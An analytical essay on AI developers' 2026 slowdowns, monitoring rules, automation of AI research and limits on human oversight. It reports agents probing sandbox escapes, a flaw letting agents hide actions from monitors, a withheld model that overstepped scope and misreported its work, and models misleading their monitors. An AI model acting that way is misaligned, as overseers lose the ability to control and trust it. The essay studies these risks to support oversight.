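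OpenAI also introduced monitoring that it expects to keep. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. This rule is close to the bright lines that Schelling recommended, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored runs need. That is a daily expense, whereas a two-week pause happens once and takes up about 4% of a year. A company under pressure from rivals would therefore save more by trimming the monitoring than by skipping the next pause, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

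The August measures did not prevent another incident about a month later. This time OpenAI stopped more of its work, including internal use of its most capable models with tools. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the restart date as 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September.

OpenAI seems to have used the 11 days well. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and cut its research models off from the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other organisations use, so the pause also helped people outside the company. OpenAI concluded that it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether a harder route exists.

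Outsiders have had to take most of this on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

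OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Such a lag would weaken a conditional limit. A rival that had paused in September to match OpenAI, and relied on its announcements, could have stayed paused for three weeks longer than OpenAI did.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of prevention. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said in late September that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

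These faults directly weaken people's control of an agent. The programmer at the online shop can't safely have an agent repair the payment code if it might ignore her instruction to leave the customer records alone. If the agent's report is also unreliable, she can't count on it to reveal the problem. Fixing these faults before release protects every user, including those who would never have checked the agent's work.

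But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product. The company said the result fell short of what it wanted and did not cite a rule that forbade the release. The decision shows that a developer will give up a planned product over a defect in control, but it doesn't show that a developer would withhold a model that behaved well enough to sell.

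The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI still released it, with more monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. Those filters may stop some misuse by customers, but they don't limit how much of its own research OpenAI hands to the model.

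### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's first slowdown was reactive. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks, often simulated, on which a model trains. The pause did not affect Anthropic's other training.

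In November Anthropic delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, although that number doesn't show how many were serious.

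Moving staff to other work may restrain a company more than setting a date does. If Anthropic started training in January with its senior engineers still working on security, it would probably go more slowly than before. It could move them back, but their colleagues would notice, and some might object.

The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The internal delay limits the company's own use of the model, which a pause on release alone would not restrict.

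Anthropic says the delay to its next model was preventive, although the company also had its own incidents in the summer to learn from. Mowshowitz cautions against seeing too much virtue in such choices. He thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing to its own short-term disadvantage, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

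Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice if that were true, or why the company would then stop. With an if-then commitment, Anthropic would at least specify in advance what evidence would make it stop.

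Outside evidence on Anthropic's pace makes the delay look smaller. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that development was moving at around twice the previous year's speed, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If Anthropic worked at that speed for 46 weeks and made no progress in the other six, it would still achieve about 1.8 times as much in the year as at the old pace. The real figure would be higher, because other research continues while pre-training waits.

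METR did not check whether Anthropic kept to its delay, but its assessment shows how hard such a check could be. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended this by saying that publishing what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for anyone else to check. Proof that a company has slowed down may include information that would help its rivals speed up. An evaluator can see the evidence in private and publish only a conclusion, as METR largely did, but then the public has to trust the evaluator.

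### Warnings from staff

On 24 November, six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The sources described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. They said that in some tests the systems had been difficult or even impossible to control.

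The employees disagreed about the remedy. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some thought their companies could still fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* adds that several employees worried that executives would put profit before safety and had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

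Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what most of the staff at two large companies think. People who are alarmed may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. But these sources have seen models that the public hasn't, and they described some specific failures that an evaluator could test for.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is correct, and it is a reason not to rely on delayed releases. A company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it for its own staff protects its customers, but its researchers still work with the model every day. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, but those requirements would not address the risk inside the company unless they also covered internal use.

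The warnings don't seem to have caused Anthropic's delay. The coverage on 24 November already mentioned that the company had postponed pre-training to strengthen security. Staff may have argued for the delay privately before that, but there is no evidence either way.

### What a waiting period can do

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is the only one of these measures aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. Business Standard describes it as experimental.

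A simple calculation gives the most it could achieve. Suppose each model helps to build the next, and call each new model a generation. If building a generation takes *T* days and the company then waits *w* days before using it, the number of generations in a year is at most

365 / (*T* + *w*).

With a 14-day wait, the results are:

| Days to build a generation | Generations a year, no wait | Generations a year, 14-day wait | Reduction |
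|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 7% |
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 13% |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 32% |
| 7 | 52 | 17 | 67% |
| 1 | 365 | 24 | 93% |

A two-week wait between generations makes little difference when each generation takes three months to build, but it cuts the number of generations by two-thirds when each takes a week. However fast building becomes, the wait limits developers to about 26 generations a year (365/14).

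The effect is clearer if each generation takes half as long to build as the one before, so the first takes 90 days, the second 45 and the third 22.5. Without a wait, ten generations take just under 180 days, and all later generations would arrive within the next few hours. Build times couldn't really keep halving like that, because training needs time and computing power, but this is the sort of runaway process that people fear. With a 14-day wait after each model, the ten generations take about 306 days and later ones arrive roughly every two weeks, so the process is still fast but no longer runs away.

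These figures hold only if research stops during the wait, but it continues. Anthropic can keep using its older models, and it can use the new one for safety work. Let *r* be the speed of progress towards the next generation during the wait, as a fraction of the speed once Anthropic can also use the new model for that research. If *r* is one half, a 14-day wait produces as much progress as 7 days at full speed, so it delays the next generation by only 7 days. The maximum at *T* = 90 then rises from 3.5 to 3.8 generations a year, and at *T* = 7 it rises from 17 to 26.

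If *r* is 0.8 and *T* is 7, the older model finishes the next generation on the ninth day, before the wait is over. The ceiling of 26 then no longer holds, and the rule ensures only that the models doing the research are at least two weeks old. Safety work also raises *r* if it makes models more capable. But *r* is low when each new model is a far better researcher than the last, so the exemptions weaken the rule least in that case, which is also when a runaway loop is most likely.

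The wait could also overlap with time the company would have spent anyway. If Anthropic normally tested a model for two weeks before letting it do research, the rule would add no delay. Outsiders can't judge the rule's effect without knowing how soon after training Anthropic started using its earlier models.

How people use the 14 days also matters. If a generation takes a week, the waits add up to about 243 days a year, but they come in separate fortnights, and there is a new model to examine after each one. Anthropic had already found in 2024 that a three-month interval between evaluations led to rushed work. The wait also ends after 14 days whatever the tests show. This makes compliance easy to judge, but the rule never requires anyone to decide that a model is safe to use. As Business Standard points out, there is no common method for deciding that.

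Competition makes the rule hardest to keep when new generations are built quickly, which is also when the rule is useful. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of a competitor that builds at the same speed and never waits. If Anthropic waits 14 days each generation, it loses its lead after six to seven generations. That takes about 22 months if each generation takes three months to build, but only four and a half months if each takes a week. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, which is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require, but a longer wait would use up the lead sooner.

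### What the slowdowns cost

OpenAI has not quantified the "real competitive cost" of its September pause. During those 11 days, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Neither company paused to match OpenAI. But companies prepare such launches long in advance, so the dates aren't evidence that either sped up to exploit the pause.

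Google followed with more Gemini 4 models in the autumn. Gigazine's *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* (2026) reports that Google overtook Anthropic in daily spending on OpenRouter, a platform that gives users access to many companies' models, for the first time in 2026. This is the best evidence that customers moved, but it is little evidence about the effects of restraint, because Gemini 4 Neon matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 on a coding comparison at about half the cost per task, which is reason enough to switch. OpenRouter's users can also change models unusually easily, unlike a ministry that has built its casework around one supplier.

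The comparison still shows how quickly a developer might lose business if a slowdown left it with an older or more expensive model. OpenAI added to the pressure not to slow down in November. According to InfoCity, it claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on a test of AI agents' work, at a twentieth of the cost.

Evidence of how investors react to a slowdown is mixed. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a discussion on LessWrong, describes a scenario in which a pause costs Anthropic perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day. When Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, its newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, after dipping below their offer price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading can't settle how investors would react to a pause, especially as the delay was already public. The pause in the scenario is also much harsher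 than the delay, because Anthropic can't finish training its next model or sell its current one until it solves a safety problem. Investors may tolerate a six-week delay with a target date but still sell their shares if a pause has no such date.

Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was targeting a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and in November that it was raising money at $1.25 trillion. The pause could have contributed to the difference, but so could competition from rivals, OpenAI's prices or investor sentiment.

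Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. On those figures, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but at most about a quarter of the American lead over China. Rivalry with China is therefore a weak argument against a single delay of this length, though it gets stronger with each further delay.

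On 30 November, OpenAI called for shared standards so that more cautious companies wouldn't lose out, but it did not announce a matching delay. It also published its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it called the figures competitively sensitive. OpenAI treats perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it, with other tests, to set common thresholds. Before a model could pass the first threshold, its developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor it. The proposal didn't slow OpenAI down, but it could make a later agreement easier.

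OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been able to afford the slowdowns partly because they kept selling their existing models, which were their main source of income. During any pause, the online shop could therefore still hand over more of its repairs to these models, and a ministry could hand over more of its casework.

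## Does AI autonomy grow while limits are in force?

In 2026 Anthropic handed far more of its AI research to its own models while its safety framework was in force. This didn't require breaking a rule, because the framework's thresholds concern what models can do and how fast research is going, not how much of the work people still do. A limit that doesn't apply to delegation can't slow it, though more autonomy doesn't prove that people are losing control.

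### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in early 2025. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier.

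Both figures measure code, not who makes the decisions about it. A programmer who describes a feature, rejects an AI's first two attempts and accepts the third has made the important choices without typing any of the code. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the figures suggest a helpful technology rather than a great leap.

An eightfold rise in code also doesn't mean eight times as much research. An online discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, helps explain why. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of coding and of other work, Amdahl's law limits how much faster coding can speed up research. A researcher who used to spend half her week coding could at most double her experiments, even if coding now took no time, so she would need only twice as much code. To need eight times as much, she must have been spending at least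 seven-eighths of her week on coding. It seems more likely that staff now use code more freely, for instance to test ideas they would once have skipped. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

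AL3 resembles the level on Feng and colleagues' scale where the person is a collaborator, and AL4 resembles the levels where the person is a consultant or an approver. A quarter of the work seems to have crossed the line between them in six months. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages, and people may do a lot of thinking that they never write down. The boundary is also a matter of judgement, and so much of the work is close to it that a slightly more generous rater could change the result considerably.

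Two measurements are also too few to predict how the share will grow. If it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude would lead about half the work by February 2027 and all of it a year later. But the ratio of work Claude led to work it didn't rose at least 35-fold between February and August. If the ratio rose as much again by February 2027, the share would exceed 90%. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that puts near-full automation at the end of 2027. All these projections assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first ones, which seems doubtful.

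OpenAI's public claims are harder to compare. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance AI research by March 2028. This target doesn't show how much of OpenAI's research AI already does.

### What METR found about the pace

METR's November assessment examined speed rather than delegation. Its researchers spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's data, interviewed about 15 employees, and compared how fast benchmark scores grew before and after October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the scores grew 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

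Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other developers' models. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary work. If progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, a return to the normal rate would look like acceleration.

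METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. If the pace doubled, AI use alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level.

Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, putting their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

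Anthropic's researchers told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone. Research could therefore accelerate a great deal before anyone fully automated it, and a limit that applied only at full automation would come too late. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk.

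Outsiders can easily miss these changes because the newest models have not been released. Anthropic's documents had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. A pause on public release would make this problem worse if the developer kept using new models internally, because its staff would delegate more and more to models that nobody outside had seen.

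### A threshold that is hard to locate

A limit on automated research takes effect only when somebody decides that a model has crossed the threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but hadn't yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

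METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

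Ajeya Cotra of METR thought in November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though this was not an official METR finding. McCandlish said the same week that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including its status under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's uncertainty, since the researchers wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. So Anthropic could have judged itself above or below the threshold in good faith. A rule for such cases could assign the burden of proof, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts does. A similar rule for research would require the stricter safeguards whenever the range of plausible estimates included the threshold.

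### From approving to watching

As individual users gain experience, they also give agents more autonomy. In Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, newcomers let the agent approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from its user. Many experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong, which is closer to Feng and colleagues' observer role than to their approver role. The figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments. People who disliked automation may also have given up before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users more trusting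 as a group.

Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its requests for permission. Users may be approving requests without reading them, or 93% of the requests may be harmless, in which case an attentive user would approve the same share. An employer could test this by inserting some requests that nobody should approve and counting how many are approved.

AI doesn't make careful reading much faster. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, which the company recognises as an example of Amdahl's law. When writing code was slow, reviewers could keep up without anyone planning for it. Now a developer has to let code wait, have another AI system review it, or accept that people will read less of what they approve.

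### Why people stop checking

People check a machine less when it usually gets things right, which researchers call automation complacency. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The system corrected most faults, and the volunteers had to catch the rest. They missed far more faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. The problem disappeared when watching the gauges was their only job, which suggests that people had moved their attention to other tasks because the system seemed to need less monitoring.

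The programmer at the online shop starts an agent on the payment code so that she can do other work. The longer the agent goes without a mistake, the more reasonable it seems to stop watching it. A rule that she must approve its changes doesn't ensure that she pays enough attention to review them well.

Approval fatigue can set in even if a programmer distrusts the agent, because it comes from the number of requests. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found something similar among 112 primary-care clinicians whose software reminded them about tests and treatments. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. Clinicians tired of reminders ignore them, while programmers tired of permission requests click "yes", but both choose the response that lets them get on with their work. An extra approval step can therefore make the existing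 ones less effective.

Organisations can lower their standards without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster that killed seven astronauts. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. When engineers found damage to the rings after a flight, they studied it, found reasons to believe the joint could tolerate it, and approved the next launch. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, so the engineers judged the next case by a looser standard.

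Vaughan's engineers followed their procedures and wrote down their reasoning, so the problem wasn't carelessness. An AI developer could do the same with its agents. Suppose staff find an agent has looked at a file outside its task. They investigate, decide the file wasn't sensitive, and let the work continue. If ten similar cases end harmlessly, they may not investigate the eleventh. The rule can weaken this way even if everybody wants to keep it, whereas Schelling's "salami tactics" need someone who wants to weaken it.

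### Losing the skill to object

Reviewers also need to know enough to recognise a mistake. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

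The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The doctors were also busier in the second period. The study suggests that skill can fade within months, but doesn't prove it.

Some skills last longer than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure. This is a concern for supervision because a person approving an AI's actions has to notice problems and understand the situation, and rarely needs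 to do the task by hand.

A person who starts out with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at Anthropic, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a test afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill a reviewer needs most. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write everything, so using AI doesn't inevitably prevent learning.

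### How many reviewers would it take?

Even skilled and attentive reviewers can only handle so much. The number of people who have to be reviewing at any moment is

agents × requests per agent per hour × seconds per request / 3,600.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. If each agent asked for one approval an hour and a person took 30 seconds to decide, each hour's requests would take 250 hours to review, so 250 people would have to be reviewing at all times. To do this day and night with staff on 40-hour weeks, Anthropic would need about 1,050 reviewers, not counting cover for holidays or illness. Each would decide 960 cases in an eight-hour shift, which seems very likely to cause approval fatigue.

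The assumed rate of one request an hour is low. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour. Requiring a person to approve every decision would take around 11,200 people on duty at any moment.

Suppose the company can have only 50 people reviewing at a time. Something then has to change:

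| What changes | With 250 reviewers | With 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Requests from each agent | One an hour | One every five hours |
| Time for each request | 30 seconds | 6 seconds |

Hiring more reviewers costs money, and running fewer agents means giving up output that a rival might keep. To reduce the number of requests, someone has to decide which actions no longer need approval. The last row is the most dangerous because nobody has to decide anything. As the number of agents grows, reviewers spend less time on each request, and the company can still truthfully say that a person approved every one.

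Anthropic's own system is mostly automated. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of these. If each took an hour, that would be little more than one full-time job. Engineers also supervise the agents they use, so people see far more than 50 cases, but only those 50 or so reach someone other than the engineer who wants the work finished.

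### Delegation without a loss of control

Control doesn't have to fall when delegation rises. A manager who stops reading every letter her staff send can still run her department, provided she can look at any letter, correct it and reverse the decision behind it. Programmers long ago stopped reading most of the machine code their compilers produce, and hardly anyone thinks they lost control of their programs. But compilers are more predictable than agents. A compiler translates the same program the same way each time, while an agent told to fix a payment fault can choose between many ways of doing it, a few of which may be unacceptable.

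Software is also easier to undo than most work. If an agent adds a bad change to the shop's code, the programmer can usually restore the old version, but she can't unsend an email to a customer. In its study of agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents as irreversible. If the same share applied to the billion decisions inside Anthropic in August, 8 million would be irreversible, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each would keep about 90 people busy at every moment of the month. Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would therefore be expensive but possible, while requiring it for every action would be unworkable. But the narrower rule could miss actions that are reversible today but won't be in a year, once other work depends on them.

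Automated monitors could also give people more control than tired reviewers do. The block rate alone can't show whether they do, because it would be low if the agents rarely misbehaved or if the monitor missed nearly all harmful actions. Blocking one in 47,000 of a billion actions means blocking about 21,000. If all of those blocks were correct and tests showed that the monitor caught 90% of harmful actions, it would have missed about 2,400 that month. If it caught only half, it would have missed about 21,000.

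An organisation could distinguish healthy delegation from a loss of control by tracking a few things as its agents take on more work:

| Measurement | Control is holding | Control is slipping |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults that reviewers catch | Steady as the volume grows | Falling, especially late in a shift |
| Planted harmful actions that monitors catch | Steady, including against newer models | Falling as models improve |
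| Time to undo a month of agents' work | Short and predictable | Longer each time, or unknown |
| Faults that staff can repair with the agents off | About as many as before | Fewer each year |
| Reviewers' ability to explain what they approved | Good without the agent's help | Good only with the agent's summary |

The share of code that Claude writes and the share of research that it leads would look the same in both columns, because they measure how much work people have handed over, not whether people could take it back. METR's estimate of pace doesn't distinguish the two cases either, though it shows how quickly the answer could change.

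These tests can show a decline only if there are earlier results to compare them with. Budzyń and colleagues could detect one because the clinics had records from before they used AI. A developer that first tests its staff after most of them have stopped writing code will have no such baseline. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period doesn't provide one, because its staff keep working with the older models during that time and getting used to them.

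## Can a few developers' limits protect a whole society?

Even if every leading American developer kept all its limits from now on, people could still gradually lose control, because most decisions to rely on AI happen outside these companies. Customers can build systems that give a restricted model more autonomy, or buy a less restricted one. An institution can also keep a person formally in charge who does little more than accept an AI system's advice.

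### Adding autonomy to a restricted model

A developer can restrict what its model does, but the customer's software determines what happens to the model's answers. Suppose a developer sells an online shop a model that may suggest commands but not run them. A programmer could write a short program that runs each suggested command, sends the result back to the model and asks for the next one. The shop would then have an agent, even though the model still only suggests commands. If the developer instead sold an agent that asked permission before deleting anything, a similar program could answer "yes" every time.

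Hacktron, a company that sells security testing, uses software of this general kind to give a model its tasks and tools. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, describes a test that ran eight models in the same software to see how many of 15 known flaws in a web application each could rediscover. The software let the models read code and write test scripts but kept them off the internet. Hacktron, as the customer, set those limits and could have loosened them without asking any model's developer.

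If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may notice that approvals arrive within a fraction of a second, and it can close an account that breaks its terms. But by closing the account, it would lose a paying customer, who could switch to another provider.

### Switching to another supplier

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face sought help from closed models, which customers can use only through a provider, but their safeguards blocked its requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. So it used GLM, a downloadable open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The closed models' safeguards were meant to prevent misuse, not to limit autonomy, but a company that couldn't buy an unattended agent from one supplier could switch to another in the same way.

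Many large companies already have an alternative to closed AI. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that, according to Mozilla, 73% of large enterprises use closed AI and 57% use open models. If the figures describe the same companies, at least 30% use both.

On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of the text that companies process rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to an estimate cited by @IT. Yet Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on the platform between May and September 2025. The periods differ, but customers may be sending large amounts of routine work to cheap open models and paying for closed ones when quality matters most. Mozilla's chief technology officer says the choice depends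 more on the task than on the organisation. If customers do split their work this way, limits on the best closed models would miss much of the routine office work that matters for a gradual loss of control.

### Deciding in name only

Kulveit and colleagues warn that politicians could go on signing laws that AI systems recommend and draft. Officials who tried to review this advice might need more AI to do it. A rule requiring human approval wouldn't help, because a person would already be approving every law.

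Suppose officials at a ministry decide benefit claims after reading an AI system's recommendation. On their own, they would disagree with the system in 10% of cases, but after seeing its recommendation they overrule it in only 1%. The recommendation therefore stands in nine out of ten cases where they would have disagreed, although an official signs every decision. The officials may be right to defer, if the recommendation reflects something they missed. To find out, the ministry could have some officials record a decision before they see the recommendation, and then check whether they or the system were right more often.

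The case for this route is weaker than the case for the other two because it is still only theoretical. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a better AI system could make the problem worse, because officials would have better reasons to defer to it.

### How far behind are the alternatives?

How long a limit can help depends on how soon somebody else offers the same ability. For open-weight models, researchers usually measure this by finding when a closed model first did as well as a new open one. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests, and its *Open-weight models* has newer results for cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer, tracks a general index, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

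| Who is behind | Estimated lag | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, general ability | Mostly 2 to 6 months at release | December 2026 | Head Topics |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
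| China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months | April 2026 | CAISI |
| China's GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months | June 2026 | CAISI |
| One leading US developer behind another | About 2 months | April 2026 | Calculated from Epoch AI |

The same method can be used to compare US developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, scored 156.2 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released eight weeks earlier, scored 156.6. Meta's Muse Spark came out nine weeks after an Anthropic model with a similar score. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the order of these models is doubtful, but these gaps fit Amodei's estimate of a few months.

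The Chinese and open-weight lags mostly describe the same models, because nearly all the best open-weight models come from China. The lags also vary with the test. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites Amodei's claim in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. It contrasts this with a Chinese model that came out ten weeks later and rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. But general benchmarks don't measure those cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI's October figure for the cybersecurity lag is at the low end of Amodei's range.

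### How much time a limit buys

Suppose the leading developer finishes an agent that could handle a ministry's casework unattended, and decides not to sell it. If an American rival is two months behind and open-weight models are four to eight months behind, the timeline looks like this:

| Months after the agent is ready | If only the leader holds back | If all leading US developers hold back |
|---|---|---|
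| 0 | The ministry can't buy an equivalent | The ministry can't buy an equivalent |
| 2 | A US rival sells one | The ministry still can't buy one |
| 4 | An open-weight equivalent may also exist | An open-weight equivalent may exist |
| 8 | An open-weight equivalent probably exists | An open-weight equivalent probably exists |

A limit that only one developer keeps therefore delays the ministry by about two months, while a limit that all the leading American developers keep delays it by four to eight months. If the one developer isn't in the lead, its limit causes no delay, because a rival already sells something as good.

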